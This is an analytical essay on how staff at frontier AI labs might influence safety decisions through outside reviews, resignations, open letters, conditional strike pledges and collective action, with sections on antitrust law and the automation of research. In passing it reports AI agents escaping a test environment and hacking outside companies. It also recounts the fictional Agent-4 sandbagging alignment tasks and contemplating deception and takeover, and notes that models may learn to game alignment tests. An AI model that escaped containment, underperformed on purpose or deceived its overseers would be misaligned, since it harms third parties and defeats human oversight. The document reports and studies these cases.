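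Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. A safety researcher who thinks a model is dangerous therefore rarely has a result that a sceptical colleague would have to accept. Executives who want to go ahead can usually find a reasonable expert who interprets the evidence in their favour.

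### What an outside reviewer has to take on trust

An independent review could strengthen the researchers' position by confirming their findings. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much such a review depends on the company.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were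 not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public has to take this judgement on trust. METR had to trust that Anthropic's researchers had put the relevant facts in the report, and everyone had to rely on tests that a misaligned model might be able to recognise.

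METR had more access for its next reviews, in November, but could publish less of what it learned because of Anthropic's redactions. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

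Outside reviewers can make a company improve the argument in its risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR published the review in May, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered. The reviews of the August report also appeared months after the models were in use. Only the company's own staff are likely to see evidence of misalignment early enough to affect a release.

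*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the labs, and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. The point about authority is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, and staff found the fourth hacking incident while preparing transcripts for METR. An outside body can make internal researchers harder to ignore even if it cannot stop a release.

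### What changed after the resignations

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their departure.

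Two weeks after the two men left, OpenAI announced the board safety committee that later gained the power to delay releases. Their departures probably contributed, because Leike's criticism had made OpenAI's treatment of safety a public controversy. But the company had other reasons to reassure people, since it was also facing anger over its exit agreements and preparing to train a new model. The researchers had wanted computing power and priority for their work, and got neither. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued similar research there.

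Two more resignations drew attention in February 2026, but neither person presented evidence of a misaligned model. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse the company of anything specific. Anthropic thanked him and said he was not its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and wrote in a New York Times essay that a chatbot that knows people's fears and beliefs could be used to manipulate them.

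Neither resignation is known to have changed company policy. Sharma's warning did not stop Anthropic from introducing, two weeks after his letter, a version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. The company must have been working on the new text before he left, so the timing does not show that he caused the change or that he left because of it.

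When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, his posts drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He had worked at the two companies for three years, on pretraining rather than on safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares there would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He told her he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would later.

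Coxon gave up money to say this, which made him credible, but he disclosed no new finding about a model. The statements from people who stayed were more surprising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

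Within five days, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan for slowing frontier AI development. In it he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders also responded to Coxon, saying he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

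Much of this had begun before Coxon left. In July, more than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after its models broke into outside systems, and Anthropic had also slowed training. Anthropic was already preparing transcripts for METR that month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly backed a slower pace two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably affected when Amodei published and how many people read him, but Anthropic is unlikely to have devised the whole plan in five days.

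The resignation did not stop any training either. On the day Coxon left, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. Amodei's reply also shows how an executive can weaken such a protest. He agreed with Coxon about the danger, which shifted the argument to what to do about it, where they disagreed.

The security incidents appear to have had a more direct effect than any of these resignations. They were concrete and had harmed other organisations, and both companies slowed training soon afterwards. Safety researchers who want a company to pause may therefore achieve more by documenting such an incident than by resigning.

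### The decision point in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* imagines a case with much weaker evidence. In September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human and is designing its own successor. The safety team notices that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its internal activity, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools for reading its internal states suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI taking control.

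The team wants to go back to the previous model, Agent-3, until it understands what is happening. Other staff answer that the evidence is not proof, and that a similar scare over Agent-3 went away after extra training. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind. A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the US government responds by joining the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The researchers present their case to this committee, which votes eight to two to slow down in one ending and six to four to continue in the other. After the vote to continue, the company sidelines or fires those who keep complaining, and some of the others resign.

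In this story, the leak changes who makes the decision but doesn't determine what they decide. The wider staff act together once, when their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. They do nothing comparable for the safety team, whose members mostly protest separately and too late. The committee votes six to four, so persuading two members of the majority would have reversed the result.

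A team in that position could take several steps together before the vote.

| Joint step | What it could achieve | Likely cost to the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign one memo that proposes a specific test and a deadline | Offers the committee a choice less drastic than a shutdown | Some goodwill |
| Refuse in writing to vouch for the system | Makes executives approve it over a recorded objection | Influence over later reviews, since managers can appoint other reviewers |
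| Take the evidence to independent directors or a regulator | Involves people who may be able to overrule management | Time, and possible retaliation |
| Show the evidence to engineers outside the team | Could lead to a much wider refusal to work | Dismissal, if this breaks confidentiality rules |
| Stop work on the successor | Slows any part of the project that still needs them | Discipline, perhaps for little delay if AI does most of the research |
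| Resign together and explain why | Warns the public | Jobs, unvested shares and access to the system |

The memo should come first because the team gives up the least by sending it, and it makes the later steps easier to defend. The team should keep its demand small. A month with Agent-3 would still leave the company with half of its two-month lead. The team could also agree privately that all its members will resign if the committee refuses the test, and tell the committee so. The committee would take the threat seriously because nobody else understands the evidence as well, and it would lose the team just when it needed their advice.

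A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why a test is worth waiting for. Suppose the researchers initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the system was seriously misaligned. The warning sign they have found would appear in 60 per cent of misaligned systems but also in 15 per cent of safe ones. After seeing it, they should put the chance at

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 17 per cent

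A one in six chance of losing control of the system is far too high to ignore, even though the system is probably fine. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise that chance to 46 per cent if it also found a problem, and lower it to 9 per cent if it found none. The committee would therefore learn a great deal from a short delay to run this test, whichever result it expected.

The rest of the staff would need evidence they could judge without trusting the safety team. The evidence would be more convincing if engineers who build the models, and who have no reputation for worrying, could repeat the result. A recording of the system doing something any programmer would recognise as sabotage, such as secretly altering its successor's code, would also help. If the same behaviour returned in a new form after extra training, that would answer the objection that the last scare had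 been easy to fix. Both sides should also agree before the test which result would justify a pause, because afterwards each will be tempted to explain the result away.

A capable misaligned system might never produce such clear evidence, because it would have strong reason to avoid discovery. The safety team should therefore ask colleagues to support the test before asking them to accept that the system is dangerous. Engineers who think the danger is slight can sign that request without contradicting themselves, and a letter that many engineers can sign is more likely to change two votes.

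### Whether to leave or stay

Safety researchers who have lost confidence in their employer disagree about whether to resign. One argument for leaving is that staying lends the company credibility, since a respected safety team makes it easier to recruit idealistic people and reassure regulators. If members of that team privately consider the race to superintelligence reckless but say nothing in public, politicians may conclude that the experts have the problem under control. Researchers who leave can correct that impression without the company's permission.

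The argument against resigning is that it removes the careful people, who can then no longer object to a draft risk report. Their departure may suit the company, since a persistent critic can cause more trouble as an employee than as an outsider.

The choice between staying and leaving is hardest for the most senior researchers. They would lose the most influence by leaving, but if they stay, the company can use their names to reassure outsiders.

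Hubinger and Marks showed that a researcher can speak out publicly without leaving the company. Their statements were hard to dismiss because they were not angry former employees and still had direct knowledge of the work. Anthropic's policy forbids agreements that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, so the two men ran less risk than they would have at some other companies. Their candour may also have helped Anthropic by making it look unusually honest while it continued to build the same systems.

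Refusing to vouch for a system is often a better choice than resigning or endorsing it. A researcher who declines to sign an assessment keeps their access, and the company cannot cite their approval. If managers ignore the objection or punish the researcher for it, the researcher can still resign and give the public a much clearer reason than Sharma gave. Staying is hard to justify once a researcher has to reassure outsiders of something the researcher does not believe.

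Coxon asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not tell them that they had to quit.

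## Can staff at rival companies act together?

The main weakness of protest at a single company is that if its staff block a project, a competitor can do it instead. Coxon put this thought to his former colleagues as "it's happening anyway". The replacement objection no longer applies if staff act at all the relevant companies at once, and employees of rival labs made two large attempts at this in 2026.

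In February, employees of Google and OpenAI urged both companies to refuse the Pentagon's terms for military AI, but OpenAI made its own agreement within days and Google followed in April. In July, staff from most of the leading American labs asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, but President Trump has rejected such calls. The signatories did not threaten to withhold work on either occasion.

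### When a competitor can take over

The objection that a rival will take over the work is strongest when several firms can do it. Google's staff ended their company's part in Project Maven, but Palantir carried it on. In *An Open Letter to the Department of War and Congress*, American technology founders, engineers and investors wrote that when a customer and a supplier cannot agree, "the normal course is to part ways and work with a competitor". This is a good argument for their purpose, which was to defend Anthropic against government retaliation. But employees who want to keep AI out of a certain kind of weapon would fail if the customer found a competitor willing to supply it.

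A project is harder to replace when only one company can do it. If staff hold back their lab's next model, they delay the dangerous capability only until the hold ends or the nearest competitor outside the protest catches up, whichever comes first. If that competitor is four months behind, a three-month hold delays the capability by three months, but a year-long hold delays it by only four. A four-month gap is realistic. A reader of *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a researchers' pledge, estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leader. The gap can also change during a protest, because a competitor may slow down if it has been copying the leader, or speed up if it hires the protesters.

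A refusal can also set a precedent. Once Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms, employees at other companies could ask for the same limits rather than draft their own. But xAI had already set the opposite precedent by accepting the terms. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, xAI's Grok could not fully replace Claude, the first model the military had used in its most sensitive work. The Pentagon therefore had good reason to want OpenAI or Google as well, and for a few days employees at those two companies had some chance of deciding whether it could replace Anthropic.

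### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By late February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating for more than two months over Anthropic's refusal to allow its model to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* quotes a Pentagon memorandum of 9 January that ordered officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. They also threatened to make it supply the model without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private firms for national defence. On 26 February, Dario Amodei refused to drop the limits.

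By that evening, more than 200 people had signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", about four-fifths of them from Google and the rest from OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified each signature but let people withhold their names from the public.

The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in", and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They asked the leaders of both companies to put their rivalry aside and keep refusing to allow the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

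A company that expects its rival to refuse the Pentagon's terms may still accept them if it gains enough by doing so alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract on those terms is worth $200 million to each company, whatever the other does. If both refuse, the Pentagon accepts limits, and each gets a contract it values at $300 million because it also avoids a quarrel with its staff. A company that refuses alone gets nothing. Each should then refuse if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to refuse, so a staff letter that raises its confidence could change its decision.

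But suppose a company that accepts while the other refuses wins all the work, worth $400 million. Each company then does better by accepting, whatever the other does, so a letter that convinces it the other will refuse no longer changes its decision.

Events fitted the second case better. On the Thursday evening, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's red lines but wanted a contract for classified work. The next day, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI secured its own deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI seemed to have agreed to terms Anthropic had rejected, and Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

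People kept signing after the deal. The total reached 787 by Monday 2 March, with 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put it at almost 1,000. Monday's signatories were about 1 per cent of OpenAI's staff and less than 0.5 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company. Managers also most needed to know what the rival company's leaders would decide, and the letter didn't include that. Google's leaders, for example, could learn from it only what some of OpenAI's employees wanted.

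Other groups of technology workers tried to broaden the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes their demand that executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon reject the Pentagon's approaches and tell workers about the companies' contracts with the immigration and border agencies.

Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan reported no other resignations over the deal. In March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits against the government, and within hours more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jeff Dean, submitted a brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal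 capacity and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness.

The letter did not stop either company from signing, though it may have affected what OpenAI asked for. Altman endorsed the red lines on the evening the first 200 names appeared, and he later promised to renegotiate parts of the deal. By then customers were boycotting OpenAI, and Altman had reason to avoid looking less principled than Amodei, so the staff's influence is hard to isolate. The brief probably helped Anthropic more than the letter did. Its signatories worked for companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, so their support was hard to dismiss as self-interest. A judge later condemned the government's treatment of Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that the brief changed the ruling.

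### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July, employees of rival labs tried to get around the replacement objection by appealing to an authority over all the companies. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later, the employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reproduces the text.

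The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They said society might need more time, but each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

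A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories. Mowshowitz gives a total of 1,224 the next day, and Willison gives 1,324 a few days later. The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared an early count with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
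| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, especially the last. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so Trask seems to have compared signatories from the whole company with the staff of DeepMind alone. Participation was much higher among senior people. The signatories listed in Fortune (2026) include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, xAI.

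OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had publicly called for a globally coordinated way to pause as early as 4 June, so its employees did not have to persuade the company.

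The staff offered the government their credibility, rather than threatening their employers with delay or asking them for a concession, as a strike threat or protest letter would. Officials cannot easily judge whether AI research is close to automation, and people whose pay depends on rapid progress are persuasive witnesses when they say it may need to slow down. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes talks to policymakers said that such statements give them cover to consider a much wider range of actions. Another reader was more sceptical, recalling that the physicists who signed a letter opposing nuclear weapons had little political influence. This reader thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as the OpenAI letter did in 2023.

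The sceptic is right about this weakness. A government can bind every company in its territory and negotiate with other countries, which no group of employees can do. But it does not need the signatories' labour as their employers do, so they cannot penalise it for ignoring them by refusing to work.

Management's support also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret. In February, roughly half of the first 450 signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Of those who signed July's "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, more than three-quarters gave their names. Their bosses had often signed too, so although the July total is good evidence that many insiders are worried, it is a poor guide to how many would defy their managers.

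### A mild statement or a candid one

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, welcomed the statement as progress but accused its signatories of "softpedaling". They had opened by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared them to engineers who talk about how a bridge will improve commutes while experts disagree over whether its chance of collapse is small or overwhelming. He also objected to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could contain self-improving machines. He thought the signatories should have asked for the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

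Mowshowitz shares much of Soares's alarm and would have preferred stronger wording in places, but he defended the statement as about the strongest that so many senior people would sign. Someone who thinks a slowdown is premature can still support preparing for one. People who would have rejected "pause" or "stop" could sign a statement that said "pace", and because "emerging risks" is vague, they didn't have to agree on what the risks were. The statement also refers to existing work on monitoring new models, which he read as a way to present the request to the White House as a continuation of its own policy.

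Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures. But the compromise creates a problem later, when somebody has to decide whether it is time to slow down, because the statement doesn't show how many signatories would say yes or what evidence would persuade them. With Soares's wording, fewer people would have signed, but the public would have learned more about each signatory's position. A useful next step would be a second statement that names a specific trigger for slowing down, which the same people could sign or decline.

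Company leaders have since gone further than the statement. When Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

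The signatories asked for American support for an international effort, but they have not received it, and the government has mostly opposed limits on AI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Trump also said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

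### A pledge that binds only when others join

A conditional pledge would add a threat to stop work, which both letters lacked. Under the unsigned proposal mentioned earlier, each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposer was inspired by biologists who agreed to halt work on mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

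Organisers would first survey lab employees to find out which version of the pledge they might accept. They would then collect pledges on a secure website, under real names that stayed confidential until the condition was met. Until then, the public would see only a running total for each lab, with the labs' names disguised.

Suppose that N is 100 and K is three months, and that the seven labs on the proposer's initial list have collected these invented totals:

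| Lab | Pledges | Reached 100? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 420 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 310 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 160 | Yes |
| Meta | 110 | Yes |
| xAI | 30 | No |
| Alibaba | 5 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2 | No |

More than 1,000 people have pledged to stop work, but none of them has to, because the pledge requires 100 signatories at every lab and three labs have fewer. A rule that covers every lab lets the least willing workforce block everyone else. If the organisers had required only the first four labs to reach the threshold, 1,000 people would now stop work.

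A three-month strike by these researchers would delay the next models by less than three months. In Greenblatt's model of research progress, if the strikers supplied a fifth of their labs' effective research labour, progress would slow by about 12 per cent and each lab would lose roughly ten days. If they supplied half, the delay would be about a month. Organisers who want a real delay should therefore care more about who signs than how many do, and might count only people who work on training the next model.

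By the same arithmetic, staff at the leading labs could strike for three months without waiting for xAI, because a delay of one month would not let a lab that is two to five months behind take the lead. But the reader who estimated the gap concluded that a full stop of a year would need people from xAI to join, and the 30 in the example would hardly slow xAI.

Chinese researchers would be harder to recruit than xAI's. The proposer expects them to be under closer government scrutiny, have fewer precedents for this kind of protest, and risk more than losing a job. If they cannot take part safely, a strike conditional on their joining would never happen. Leaving them out of the condition could reduce signatures in America, where many people fear giving up the lead to China. A short strike seems the best compromise, because American staff could tell colleagues that no Chinese lab would overtake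 them while it lasted.

The length of the strike also matters to foreign staff in the United States. According to the proposal, about two-thirds of the country's top AI researchers were educated abroad, and some of them depend on a work visa. An H-1B holder dismissed in the first week of a three-month strike would reach the 60-day limit for finding a new sponsor before the strike ended. Promises from other companies to hire anyone dismissed would help, as Microsoft's promise helped OpenAI's staff in 2023. But a competitor that hired strikers to build models would defeat the strike's purpose.

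The hardest practical problem is verifying that each person works at a lab. Without verification, outsiders could inflate the totals and trigger a strike that hardly anyone joins. The obvious check is to send a message to each person's work email address, but the employer may be able to read it. The proposer admits to having no safe solution. The organisers of the February letter verified people who wanted to stay anonymous, but an employee takes a bigger risk by giving a stranger proof of a plan to stop work than by signing a letter. If the list of names were stolen, managers could use it to dismiss people before the strike began.

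Secrecy about names makes bluffing easier too. Someone could pledge to enjoy being counted, expecting the condition never to be met, and withdraw when the total came close. The proposer would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances changed, which is fair but also lets bluffers withdraw. Organisers could close withdrawals once a lab reached, say, 80 of its 100 pledges, except for people who had left the company. They could also hide small totals, since a public count of only seven would discourage others from pledging.

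The proposer thinks a failed pledge would still be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so strengthen the case for regulation. This is only partly convincing, since few pledges might mean that researchers are not very worried, but might also mean that they feared for their visas or did not trust the website.

### What antitrust law allows

Employees of rival companies are freer to agree to stop work than their employers are to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of deals between competitors. Workers have an exemption. In the Clayton Act of 1914, Congress declared that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity", so that employers could no longer attack a union as an illegal cartel. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held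 that a union is exempt so long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups".

A conditional pledge fits this exemption imperfectly, because the participants might have no union and would be acting more for the public than for themselves. *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982) is an encouraging precedent. American dockworkers had refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and the Supreme Court held that their political motive did not by itself let a federal court order them back to work. But the employer's claim was that the dockworkers had broken their union contract, and lab researchers have no such contract. Even if the researchers' pledge is legal under antitrust law, their employers could probably still dismiss them. British law also does not protect a strike in support of workers at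 another company, so DeepMind's London staff would need their own dispute with Google and their own ballot.

Workers lose their antitrust exemption when they team up with companies to restrain trade. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that a New York electricians' union had lost the exemption by joining with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out equipment made elsewhere. Researchers who agreed among themselves to stop work for three months would therefore be in a much stronger legal position than researchers whose managers had quietly encouraged them to do it.

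A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 tests how far leaders of rival companies can go in acting together. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four people who pay for AI subscriptions accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the current name of xAI) and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They want triple damages and a court order to stop. They have no leaked documents and rely on executives' public statements, alleging an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from the government, and Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

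The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to "Pacing the Frontier", because high-ranking employees of several labs had signed it. The statement by itself should be legally safe. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a policy that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests, or to a company slowing down on its own. But a chief executive's signature can count as the company's conduct in a way that an engineer's does not, and company lawyers may now advise senior people not to sign the next letter.

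The February signatories' request to their employers was riskier, because if Google and OpenAI had agreed with each other to refuse the Pentagon's terms, the government might have called it an illegal boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against a group of independent lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until Washington, D.C. raised their fees. A case against Google and OpenAI might have come out differently because the companies would have been seeking limits on surveillance rather than higher prices. Each company could have avoided the question by refusing separately.

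A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competition. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for sharing test results, but it is much less clear for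 an agreement on when to train the next model.

An exemption looks unlikely for now. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust shield (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect themselves from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics of the industry are also suspicious of the request, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

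Researchers could organise a stoppage across several labs without action from Congress, even while their employers wait for legal protection. To stay within the labour exemption, they would be wise to keep executives off the list of signatories and decline any help from the companies. But they would then lose the senior names that probably made so many people feel safe signing in July.

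## Does automating AI research end the staff's power?

A walkout by researchers, at one lab or several, does damage only while the labs need people to do their research. The leading labs are trying to reduce that need by automating AI research, which means having AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI systems. If they succeed completely, a walkout by researchers will no longer delay the labs' work.

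AI companies have not yet automated AI research. For now, AI makes researchers more productive but cannot replace them, so a walkout may harm a company more than it would have two years ago. But staff have limited time to use this power, and the most dangerous decisions will probably come after they have lost most of it.

### Why researchers could lose their power first

AI researchers have bargaining power because few people can do their work, and a company that loses them will finish its next model late. But they are building systems that can do intellectual work, and the labs want to automate AI research early because that would speed up everything else. Once a system can do the research, a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The researchers can still walk out, but managers have little reason to give in. Workers in other fields keep their bargaining power until AI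 systems can do their jobs too.

Lovely warned researchers in May 2026, "Should you succeed, your leverage goes away first, then ours." He doubted that full automation would come that year, but wrote that when it does, companies will be able to use chips in place of the workers who are now the most expensive and hardest to replace. He advised researchers to think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it.

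Lovely may be wrong about which jobs AI will replace first. Frontier research is among the hardest intellectual work, so AI could replace many accountants before it replaces a leading researcher. The argument for acting early holds either way. A system that can do AI research without help is one of the most dangerous things a lab could build, since it could improve its successors faster than people can check them. The lab would also need its researchers less, so they would lose leverage just when they had most reason to object.

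Employees at Google DeepMind gave Steinhorn a similar reason for forming a union now, before companies claim that automation can replace researchers too. The evidence currently favours the employees. They say that DeepMind's human resources team worries about people leaving and that the company has had no layoffs in years. New recruits are also hard to train, because a new model may come out before they finish learning about the current one. But a company could weaken its staff by claiming that AI can replace them, even if the claim is false, because researchers who believe it are less likely to strike.

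Staff could try to stop their employer from automating research, but this is probably the demand it would resist most. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, using AI to build better AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Managers who believe that would rather endure a long strike than agree.

### The same walkout at three levels of automation

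A company that weighs only costs gives way when p × d × V + R > C. The effect of automation is easiest to see if only d, the delay a walkout causes, changes. As in the earlier invented example, managers see a 50% chance that staff will carry out their threat (p = 0.5), each month of delay costs $400 million (V), and the other damage from refusing is $100 million (R).

Suppose all the researchers threaten to walk out for three months. If the company can skip the tasks they do, its AI systems can continue their own work, and the company would lose only the human share of its progress. If AI does 20 per cent of the research, the walkout would set the company back 2.4 months (80 per cent of three months). If AI does 99 per cent, it would set the company back about a day.

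If the company cannot finish a model without the tasks its researchers still do, their three-month absence delays the whole programme by three months, however small their share of the work.

| Share of research done by AI | Delay if human tasks can be skipped | Expected cost of refusing | Delay if they cannot | Expected cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.4 months | $580 million | 3 months | $700 million |
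| 80% | 0.6 months | $220 million | 3 months | $700 million |
| 99% | 0.03 months | $106 million | 3 months | $700 million |

Holding back the next model for a month would cost the company $400 million. If staff walk out to demand this and the company can skip the human tasks, it should concede when AI does 20 per cent of the research and refuse when AI does 80 per cent. Staff could still win a small contract dispute worth $200 million at 80 per cent, but not at 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, a walkout costs the company $106 million, nearly all of it from bad publicity and lost applicants, so it has little more force than a petition. If the company cannot skip the human tasks, staff can win both demands at every level of automation.

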